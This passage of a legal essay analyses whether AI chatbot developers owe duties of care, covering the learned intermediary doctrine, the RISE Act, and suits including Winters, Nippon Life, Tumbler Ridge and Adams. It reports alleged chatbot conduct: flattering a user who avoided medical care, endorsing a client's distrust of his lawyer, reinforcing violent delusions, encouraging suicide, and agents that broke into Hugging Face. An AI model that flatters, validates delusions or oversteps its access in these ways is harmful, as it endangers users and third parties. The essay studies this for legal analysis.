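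Explaining an AI model's predictions did little to protect clinicians from its errors in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also highlighted areas of the patient's X-ray to explain its prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than when the clinicians worked alone.

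Experience makes professionals less likely to follow an AI system's wrong advice, but it helps less than the law assumes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Sharma (2025), a law professor, cites another study in which physicians kept following an AI system's advice after learning that the advice was wrong.

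The doctors in these tests were not treating real patients, and the researchers planted far more errors than a good product would make. Today's models are also much better. But a doctor who has seen a model give a thousand correct answers has less reason to check the next one, so better models could make this problem worse even as they reduce the total number of injuries.

Lawyers can check an AI system's output more easily than doctors can, because they can look up a case in minutes and see whether it exists, but they don't always do it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a federal judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Their client was not helped by having lawyers who were able and obliged to check the citations.

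A developer that knows from this research that doctors often miss its model's errors has reason to know that doctors are not in a position to reduce the risk, and section 6(d) would then require it to warn the patient. The warning probably wouldn't help much, because a patient who can't calculate her own dose can hardly check both the model and her doctor. Her better claim, which the learned intermediary doctrine does not affect, is that the developer should have designed the tool differently, for instance by making it cite a guideline for every dose or refuse to give one.

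The developer can still blame the doctor, and a jury may assign the doctor most of the fault for prescribing an absurd dose on the AI system's advice. But the developer should expect doctors to trust a confidently worded answer, so that trust should not break the chain of causation, just as a small firm's failure to test a free model should not.

The final reason for the doctrine is that a professional controls access. That is true of the painkiller, which requires a prescription, but not of the model, which the patient can use with just a phone.

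### The RISE Act

A bill in the US Senate would protect developers much more than the learned intermediary doctrine does. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. It would make developers immune from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional must have a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. Examples include doctors and lawyers, and Lummis also mentions engineers and financial advisors.

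In exchange, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card would describe the training data sources, tests, intended uses and known limits. The specification would contain the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the hidden prompt that precedes each conversation and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason each time. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures.

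The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services. A developer could also lose the immunity by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, but only if the missing update caused the injury. So the patient would have to show that her doctor would have read the update and changed the dose.

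In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Lummis denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity for AI" and stresses that professionals remain responsible for their advice. The argument for the bill is reasonable but incomplete. Uncertain liability may delay useful tools, professionals can understand technical disclosures better than their patients, and the disclosures would also help researchers.

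But the bill could also protect careless developers. It defines an error to include false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", which is very close to the harm that negligence law exists to prevent. A developer that never tested its model on sedative doses could admit this in the model card and avoid liability unless a court found it reckless. The patient could sue only her doctor. The driver she hit could lose his claim against the developer too, although he was nobody's client, because the immunity depends on how the professional used the product and not on who was hurt. The studies of clinicians also cast doubt on whether disclosure would let doctors catch the errors.

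Plaintiffs might use the bill's definition of a learned professional to get around the immunity. If the doctor copied the dose without thinking, his patient could argue that he did not exercise independent judgment and that the bill therefore did not apply. Developers would reply that the definition describes the profession, not what one doctor did in a particular case. If the patient were right, developers would lose the immunity when a doctor followed the AI system without thinking, which is when developers would most want it.

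The bill was written to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not voted on it by then. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Winters, and the missing doctor

Many people now ask chatbots about their health without a doctor in between. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). His complaint (Tech Justice Law, *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*) gives only his side.

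Winters had consulted several doctors about gut and pelvic problems and felt they dismissed him. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024, and when he asked about a numb thigh that October, it advised him to see a healthcare provider. He alleges that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer and he uploaded lab results and X-rays. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as heart rate, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. Relatives urged him to seek care. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for avoiding the hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

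On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed Winters, hours after ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was probably minor. His doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

Winters makes eight claims, and the main ones resemble those in the other ChatGPT suits. For these, he does not need to show that OpenAI was his doctor. He suffered bodily injury while using OpenAI's product, so he alleges a duty to "all foreseeable users". OpenAI cannot use the learned intermediary doctrine, since no doctor recommended ChatGPT or supervised its advice. Its better arguments are that Winters ignored the people around him and that it warned users. In his complaint, Winters dismisses the warning as a small label reading "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info."

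He also claims negligence per se, on the theory that OpenAI practiced medicine without a license. This would help him prove carelessness, but the licensing law would not itself create the duty. The complaint accepts this, since it describes the statute as supplying the standard of care for an independent negligence claim. The theory also faces an old objection from *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical license did not prove he had carelessly treated a patient who became paralyzed, although the state's legislature later changed the rule.

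A second California statute, which forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed person is giving the advice, seems a worse fit. It took effect on January 1, 2026, nearly six months after Winters's embolism.

OpenAI has responded, in CBS News's summary, that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. According to the complaint, an October 2025 revision to its terms forbids users to seek personalized medical advice from ChatGPT unless a licensed professional is involved. The revised terms require an intermediary but leave the user to find one, whereas the drug maker in *Cornish* knew that every patient had a doctor.

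In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which it describes as a way "to support, not replace, medical care". According to the complaint, OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health questions. A company that promotes a health product directly to the public is in much the same position as Wyeth with Norplant. Even a court that extended the learned intermediary doctrine to AI would therefore have a reason to make an exception here.

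Winters also cites a test of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases covering 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways, for 960 responses in total. The product failed to recognize more than half of the high-risk emergencies, and its crisis alerts were less reliable when the danger was greater. The study is weak evidence of what injured Winters, who used an earlier product, and its patients were invented. It matters more for anyone injured later, because OpenAI can no longer argue that it could not foresee a missed emergency. No judge appears to have ruled on the Winters complaint yet.

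### Nippon Life, and the missing lawyer

An AI system's advice may harm someone other than the person who took it. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) summarizes what Nippon alleges happened next. A year later, her lawyer told her that she had signed away the right to reopen the case. She uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it agreed that he had. She fired him and represented herself, using ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. One filing contained an invented citation.

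Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. According to Law Week Colorado's *Insurer sues OpenAI over ChatGPT legal advice*, the insurer wants about $300,000 in damages and $10 million in punitive damages. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists three claims: interference with the settlement contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law.

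None of these claims is for negligence. Because Nippon lost money without any physical injury, a negligence claim would require a relationship with OpenAI, which Nippon lacks because it never used ChatGPT or relied on it. Treating ChatGPT as Dela Torre's lawyer would not help, because lawyers generally owe no duty of care to the other side. If a human lawyer had filed the same hopeless motions, Nippon could have asked the judge to sanction him, but it could not have sued him for malpractice.

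Nippon's other claims require knowledge or intent. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts text and cannot have either. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly knew about the chats through its monitoring program. Nippon also cites OpenAI's description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI replies that persisting toward a goal is not the same as desiring it.

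Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because a book of legal forms also helps people who can't afford a lawyer, and nobody thinks the book intends anything. But the comparison fails because a book of forms can't respond to a lawyer's letter by telling his client that he deceived her.

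Nippon's licensing claim has its own difficulty. Nippon sued under an Illinois law aimed at unlicensed individuals, rather than the later 1917 statute that bars corporations from practicing law. According to Kalish, the Illinois Supreme Court said in 1841 that the older law protects a litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre fits that description of a protected litigant better than Nippon, her opponent, does.

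The Stanford Law School blog post *Designed to Cross* (2026) treats the dispute as a product liability case, arguing that OpenAI built a system with nothing to keep it from moving beyond legal information into legal advice. This is a plausible criticism of the design, but it doesn't give Nippon a plausible route to damages, since strict product liability generally excludes purely economic losses. Dela Torre might have a better claim than Nippon if the advice cost her money, though she would have to explain why she believed the chatbot over her lawyer.

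OpenAI moved to dismiss in May 2026. The motion was still pending when Kalish wrote on October 9, and there appears to have been no ruling since. If Nippon loses, the decision may show only that Nippon was the wrong plaintiff.

### Could the developer be the professional?

Some scholars would treat the people who build AI systems as professionals themselves. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) considers whether courts should judge AI modelers by a professional standard of care. He notes that many writers think modelers owe special duties to the public, but that few agree on what those duties require.

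In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides what was reasonable, but in a malpractice case the profession's own customs largely set the standard. According to a Jotwell review of Choi's article, applying the malpractice standard to AI developers could give legal force to the AI community's ethical principles. It could also protect developers, because if most laboratories release models without testing them on medical questions, a developer could cite that custom as a defense. *Walters v. OpenAI* shows how far a judge may defer to a company that leads its industry.

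Choi thinks strict liability, rather than the malpractice standard, suits AI best for now because AI is still new. Later, as AI becomes an ordinary part of life, he would apply the malpractice standard to questions that call for judgment and on which experts disagree, and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts can agree on a baseline.

Sharma argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that because the field lacks agreed standards, the law should make it mature by requiring engineers to obtain licenses, follow shared technical and ethical rules, and answer to tribunals of their peers. Her example is the AI tools built for Covid-19 in 2020. Developers produced hundreds, some within four weeks, and reviewers concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. An engineer who risked losing her license might have refused to release one, but any national scheme has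 the problem that her employer might then have replaced her with an unlicensed engineer abroad.

Professional duties usually arise from a client relationship, and a developer has no client in the ordinary sense when a stranger is hurt. But courts sometimes recognize a duty without that relationship. In *Beacon Residential v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that the principal architects of a condominium building owed a duty of care to its future homeowners, with whom they had no contract. The homeowners alleged that poor design made their homes dangerously hot. The architects knew what the building was for, and only a limited number of people could live in it.

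A developer that builds a model specifically for one hospital's patients resembles those architects, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not, because it cannot say who will rely on the model or for what. Calling a developer a professional would add little for people with physical injuries, who in most states do not need a relationship with it. It could help the shopkeeper who asked about her lease, because professional malpractice is one of the exceptions to the rule against recovery for purely economic loss. She is the closest thing to a client that a chatbot's developer has, while Nippon would still have no relationship with the developer.

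Sharma's proposal avoids the difficulty because an engineer would owe her duty to the public, so a tribunal could discipline her without deciding whether she owed a duty to any particular person. Members of the public could complain. Discipline might prevent some injuries, but revoking an engineer's license would not compensate anyone who was injured.

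## Must a developer protect other people from its users?

Nippon says that one of OpenAI's users harmed it with lawsuits. Other plaintiffs say that a user shot them, stalked them or killed a relative. Unless ChatGPT helped to create the danger, the law ordinarily doesn't require OpenAI to protect these plaintiffs from its users.

### When one person must control another

Under section 37 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, people generally have no duty of care to someone they have not put at risk of physical harm. The sections after it list the exceptions. Someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk must take care to limit it, even if that conduct was blameless (section 39). Innkeepers must take care to protect their guests, and schools their students, because they have a special relationship with them (section 40).

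Under section 41, a person can owe a duty to others because of a special relationship with someone who endangers them. A parent must take reasonable care to control a young child, a jailer to control a prisoner, and an employer to control an employee whose job helps him do harm. Mental-health professionals also owe a duty to people their patients may hurt. The list is open, so a court could add the relationship between a chatbot's developer and its user. Sections 42 and 43 cover duties that arise from taking on a task, and section 43 can protect someone who never dealt with the person who took it on.

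Parents, jailers and employers have considerable power over the people they must control. A therapist who sees a patient for an hour a week has much less, but because of a murder in Berkeley, the courts added therapist and patient to the relationships that can create a duty to protect other people.

### *Tarasoff*

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Lior recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) that the clinicians decided Poddar needed to be confined and notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

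Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The therapists objected that nobody can reliably predict violence, but the court replied that, according to the complaint, they had predicted their patient's violence.

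The court also held that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff, although they had detained Poddar and let him go, because they had no special relationship with either person. Knowing about a danger was therefore not enough to create the duty.

Later decisions and statutes narrowed the duty to warn. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighborhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because the offender had not threatened anyone identifiable. A state appeals court had already refused, in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), to make a psychiatrist warn parents that their daughter might kill herself. In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases involving serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and let therapists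 satisfy the duty by notifying the victim and the police.

The duty spread unevenly outside California. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it and four that have no rule. In Florida, where one of the suits against OpenAI is pending, an appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because it thought psychiatry too imprecise to support such a duty.

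### California's test

The California Supreme Court set out the current test in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three athletes, whose coach had sexually abused them when they were teenagers, sued the US Olympic Committee and USA Taekwondo, the sport's governing body. Under the test, a judge first considers whether a special relationship, or some other circumstance such as the defendant having created the danger, gives rise to a duty to protect. If so, the judge considers whether to limit that duty for policy reasons, weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it and how great a burden the duty would impose.

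Policy reasons can limit a duty at the second step but cannot create one, so a plaintiff who shows only that the harm was foreseeable and easy to prevent loses at the first step. In *Brown*, USA Taekwondo had a special relationship with the coach because it could bar him from the competitions where he met athletes. The Olympic Committee had no comparable control over him and owed no duty.

The federal appeals court for California had already considered a case against an online service in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). Wesley Greer used a social networking site called Experience Project to look for heroin. The site recommended groups to him and emailed him when someone replied to his post. He bought heroin laced with fentanyl from another user and died. His mother argued that the site should have warned him about the dealer.

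The court held that the site owed Greer no duty of care. The site had no special relationship with him, because it sold him nothing and only hosted his account. Its recommendations and emails did not make his situation worse, because it used the same functions for every subject. The judges worried that otherwise every website that helps people communicate would owe a duty to its users. If a site need not protect its own user from a drug dealer, a stranger's claim looks even harder to win, unless the service did more than pass messages along.

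### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the complaints described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), an automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". The plaintiffs allege that a safety team reviewed the chats and recommended telling the police, but company leaders vetoed the recommendation.

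Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI has said the chats did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. Lior describes that threshold as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI disputes parts of the plaintiffs' account and denies that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, was involved in the decision.

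Relatives and victims filed seven suits in April, including one for a wounded 12-year-old. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, for a total of 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Some of the plaintiffs are students and teachers who were at the school that day.

The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI on September 21. In its filing, quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, the province states that "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". It says it would spend any damages on community support, including a new school. Like the school districts suing social media companies, the province wants to recover its own costs from harm done to other people. It may lose for that reason even if OpenAI owed the victims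 a duty.

OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn, but its first objection is to where the lawsuits were brought. In September it filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, because they concern Canadian policing, mental-health treatment, gun laws and schools (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). At a trial, OpenAI might also blame those responsible for these areas. The province responds that the company decided in the United States not to report the shooter.

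If OpenAI wins on location, *Brown* will not decide the case. Canadian courts also start from the rule that people need not protect strangers from others. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a party owed no duty to a teenager whom a drunk guest paralyzed in a car crash. The court said a duty to act may arise in situations such as drawing people into a danger one has created or controls, supervising a vulnerable person, or running a business that carries implied responsibilities to the public. Canadian judges apply the last of these to bars that serve drunk drivers. The plaintiffs could argue that a company selling access to a chatbot is more like a bar than a party host, though a bartender serves the drunk customer in person.

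On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret. She ordered most of them released on December 8 but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives (CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She did not rule on whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty, but she called ChatGPT's responses to the shooter "a central issue in these cases". That matters because a claim about what the chatbot wrote differs from a claim that the company failed to make a phone call.

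### Three other groups of suits

A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity (Martin (2026), in *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August, according to Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

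The important difference from Tumbler Ridge is that apparently nobody at OpenAI read the chats beforehand. Joshi complains that the company's systems failed to flag them for human review (News4JAX, 2026). She also argues that the messages, taken together, revealed a plan to cause harm, possibly at Ikner's own university (CyberScoop).

In September OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has since opposed OpenAI's free-speech defense.

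A woman suing OpenAI in California as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend developed delusions while using ChatGPT and used it to produce material that he harassed her with. She says that OpenAI had already suspended his account over a safety flag and then restored it, and that when she reported him, the company acknowledged that her report was serious but did not follow up.

In the fourth group, the victim lived with the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid belief that his mother was part of a plot against him, and that she had never used the chatbot. Soelberg's own estate has also sued, but its claim is closer to the Raine family's because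 he was a user.

It seems that no judge has yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty to the victims in any of these suits.

### Is a developer like a therapist?

Lior thinks *Tarasoff* could extend to AI companies because a developer may have special knowledge of the danger a particular user poses. Some people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, and OpenAI's reviewers allegedly reached much the same conclusion about Van Rootselaar as the Berkeley clinicians did about Poddar. But the campus police in *Tarasoff* also knew about Poddar, and they owed no duty. The therapists owed one because he was their patient.

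In *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), a student with known delusions had stabbed a classmate in a university laboratory. The California Supreme Court said that in a special relationship, one party usually depends on the other, who has a good deal of control. The relationship also usually has boundaries, so the duty covers a limited community and not the public at large. The court found that a university has such a relationship with its students during class.

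ChatGPT doesn't fit this description well. A lonely user may depend on it, but it has hundreds of millions of users and anyone can open an account. OpenAI also has little control over its users. USA Taekwondo could keep the coach away from the athletes, but OpenAI could only keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. It failed to do so, and closing an account doesn't stop someone from entering a school.

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is another obstacle for plaintiffs. A young man killed himself after counseling by pastors who were not licensed therapists. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist, but the California Supreme Court held that they had no such duty, because it did not want to impose a professional's obligations on everyone who gives personal advice. A developer can point out that its chatbot is even less of a therapist than a pastor. The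 plaintiffs can reply that *Nally* concerned a danger to the person being counseled, and that the pastors, unlike the developer, had no team of reviewers who had concluded that somebody else might die.

A trial judge could still find a special relationship if staff had read the chats. But that would extend the law considerably, so the plaintiffs have good reason to look for an argument that doesn't require one.

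### Did the chatbot make the danger worse?

A plaintiff who shows that the defendant created or worsened the danger (misfeasance) doesn't need a special relationship. The best precedent is probably *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers in separate cars raced to catch him, and one killed another motorist by forcing him off the road. The station argued it had no duty to control its listeners. The California Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict against it because the station had encouraged the reckless driving, not merely failed to stop it.

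Under *Weirum*, a chatbot also differs from Experience Project, the site in *Dyroff*. Experience Project sent the same kind of notification whether a user wrote about heroin or any other subject, and another person wrote the message. ChatGPT writes its own replies in response to what the user has just told it. A reply that agrees with a man's delusion about his mother is difficult to describe as a neutral function.

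The Adams estate therefore has a strong argument on duty, if its allegations are true. It claims that ChatGPT reinforced the belief that led to the killing. Doe can make a similar argument, but much of the harm in a stalking case is emotional, so she may have to show that she was in physical danger.

The Florida State case is less clear. If ChatGPT only supplied facts that Ikner could have found in a library, it may have contributed too little to make the danger worse. Joshi's complaint describes more than that, including replies that reinforced Ikner's beliefs. Florida law may help her. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway reasoned that releasing a chatbot creates a generalized risk that the company must take care to control. On that view, Joshi would need to show only that some users would foreseeably plan violence, so OpenAI's argument that it could not have known about Ikner wouldn't rule out a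 duty. OpenAI could still use that argument to show that it had been careful.

Joshi also pleads negligent entrustment, the tort of giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court let a woman sue a store that had sold a rifle to her drunk former boyfriend, who then shot her. She could sue even though the store had no special relationship with either of them. But the clerk could see that the buyer was drunk, while nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed Ikner. A court may also doubt that giving someone access to software counts as handing over a thing. The theory would suit the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs better if OpenAI could have recognized that the second account was Van Rootselaar's.

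Much of those plaintiffs' case concerns OpenAI's failure to call the police, which on its own looks like nonfeasance. *Tarasoff* does not solve this problem, but misfeasance can. If ChatGPT's replies made an attack more likely, OpenAI had to take care to limit that risk under section 39, and failing to alert the police counts as part of its carelessness, like a driver's failure to brake. If the replies made no difference, the plaintiffs need a special relationship or an undertaking. The contents of the chat logs therefore matter more than the company's apology.

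Plaintiffs who establish misfeasance still face *Brown*'s second step. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman said that her husband's employer had carelessly exposed him to Covid-19 and that he had brought it home to her. The California Supreme Court accepted that the general duty of care could apply without a special relationship, but held that the employer owed her no duty because a duty to every worker's household would be too burdensome. OpenAI could make the same argument about the potential victims of hundreds of millions of users. The argument is harder for OpenAI to make because it already runs the systems that find dangerous users. Victory had no sure way of detecting infections, whereas the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI's own staff gave a warning that the company should have acted on.

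Causation is harder to prove than duty in nearly all these cases. OpenAI can argue that the killer's own decision broke the chain of causation, and juries will also have to decide whether the attack would have happened without the chatbot. Soelberg was already troubled, and Van Rootselaar had been posting online about violence and her mental health.

### Did OpenAI undertake to protect anyone?

OpenAI was not obliged to scan its users' conversations for signs of violence, but it chose to. The plaintiffs can argue that someone who takes on a protective task must do it carefully. British Columbia's complaint supports this theory by alleging that OpenAI said it "protected both minors and the general public" from ChatGPT's known dangers.

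A company that undertakes a service can owe a duty of care to strangers. In *Clay Electric v. Johnson* (2003), a truck killed a 14-year-old boy who was walking to his school bus before dawn on an unlit road. An electric company had contracted to maintain the streetlight there. The Florida Supreme Court let the boy's family sue the company, although he had no contract with it.

But a person who undertakes a task and does it badly is not automatically liable to everyone the task might have helped. Under section 43, the plaintiff must usually show that the carelessness made the risk greater than it would have been without the undertaking, or that someone relied on the defendant to take care. The task must also be a service to someone else, and a company that reviews accounts to enforce its own terms can argue that it was protecting itself.

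The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will struggle to meet these conditions. If OpenAI had not monitored its users, Van Rootselaar would have kept her first account, so it is hard to argue that closing it put the town in more danger. They could claim that the ban taught her to be more careful on the second account, but they would need evidence. Reliance is also hard to show, because the people in the school did not know that OpenAI had reviewed anything, and the Canadian police did not drop an investigation in the belief that the company was handling it. OpenAI's position resembles that of the police in *Tindall*, who left the icy road as dangerous as they had found it.

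General statements about safety probably do not make up for the lack of a relationship. Parents who let a child use ChatGPT because OpenAI promised to watch for trouble could plausibly claim reliance, but the parents of a child shot by a user could not make that claim.

Doe's case is the best fit for the undertaking theory because she dealt with the company directly. Suppose OpenAI told her it was looking into her report, and she put off going to court or moving because she expected it to close the man's account. She would then have relied on OpenAI, and the delay could have increased her danger. If she expected nothing from OpenAI and took every other precaution anyway, the undertaking theory fails, even though the company ignored a specific warning.

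In a similar case, *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive told her by phone that the company would deal with them. Yahoo did nothing for about two months. The federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked her negligent-undertaking claim, but let her sue on the promise. Barnes's claim was about other people's posts, so it is uncertain how much of the ruling applies to a chatbot's output. For Doe, a clear promise may help more than evidence of a careless review.

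The more a developer promises to victims who contact it, the more likely it is to owe them a duty, so its lawyers may prefer an automated reply that promises nothing.

### Should developers have to warn?

Existing law gives no clear answer, so judges will probably consider whether a duty to warn would do more good than harm. Lior's article is one of the more thorough discussions of that question. She favors a duty but takes the objections seriously.

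The most obvious difficulty is predicting violence. Trained psychotherapists do it poorly, and the people who review chat logs may have no clinical training and have never met the user. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and a filter catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. Nearly all of its roughly 100,000 flags would be mistaken. Suppose human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent users and missed none of the planners, which is better than real reviewers would do. About 1,000 innocent people would still be flagged along with the 99 planners, so ten out of every eleven calls to the police would concern someone harmless.

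Some of those innocent people would be novelists or teenagers making bad jokes. A police officer who arrives expecting a gunman can be a danger to someone who is mentally ill. Developers would have a reason to report too much, because the family of a murder victim may sue over a missed warning, while a harmless user who gets a frightening visit has a much weaker claim.

The best reply is that a duty of reasonable care doesn't require a developer to report every flag. If a careful reviewer would have thought a chat harmless, the company is not liable for staying silent. This is less reassuring in practice, because a jury would read the chat knowing that a shooting followed. But the reply works for a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the plaintiffs say reviewers recommended a referral. As in *Tarasoff*, the argument that violence is unpredictable is much weaker if the defendant's own staff predicted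 it.

Privacy is a separate objection to a broad duty. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, but a chatbot company holds the private thoughts of millions of people, including their medical and legal worries. Lior fears that such a duty would encourage companies to watch users more closely and that governments might misuse the information collected. In the United States, the duty might also raise constitutional problems about searches without a warrant.

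She also makes an argument in the other direction. *Tarasoff* forced therapists to break a strict duty of confidentiality, but chatbot companies have no comparable duty, so requiring them to warn would conflict with less. That seems right as a description of current law, though it is uncomfortable to use weak privacy protection to justify weakening it further. American privacy statutes are not much of an obstacle either. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT, and the Act already has an exception for life-threatening emergencies.

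Critics of *Tarasoff* also predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists, or avoid them altogether, so fewer violent people would get treatment. There is some evidence for this. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%. States that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways, so the figure is not conclusive. The effect on chatbot users could be weaker, since people keep using ChatGPT even though OpenAI already reports some users to the police. It is also unclear whether talking to a chatbot prevents violence as treatment can, and the plaintiffs in the suits allege that it sometimes contributes to violence.

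Poddar's therapists knew who he was and could work out whom he meant to kill, but a developer may have only an email address and an approximate location for its user, and a chat about hating everyone at school doesn't identify a victim. Under *Thompson*, a vague threat against a whole community would not require a warning. Lior notes that some courts have relied on foreseeability instead of requiring a named target. Police can often act on a threat to a particular school without knowing which students are in danger, so a duty to tell the police would make more sense for a developer than a duty to warn victims.

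A warning would also have been useless to Doe because she already knew about the danger. She wanted OpenAI to stop supplying the man with material, which it could do without identifying anyone or sending information to the police. Suspending an account harms an innocent user much less than a police visit does, so a court could reasonably require it on weaker evidence.

Lior extends the idea to users who may harm themselves. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself, and that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior suggests that users, including adults, could name an emergency contact for the company to alert. This would avoid some police visits, but a person in crisis may have named a relative he fears. Under *Bellah*, even therapists in California need not warn the family of a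 suicidal patient.

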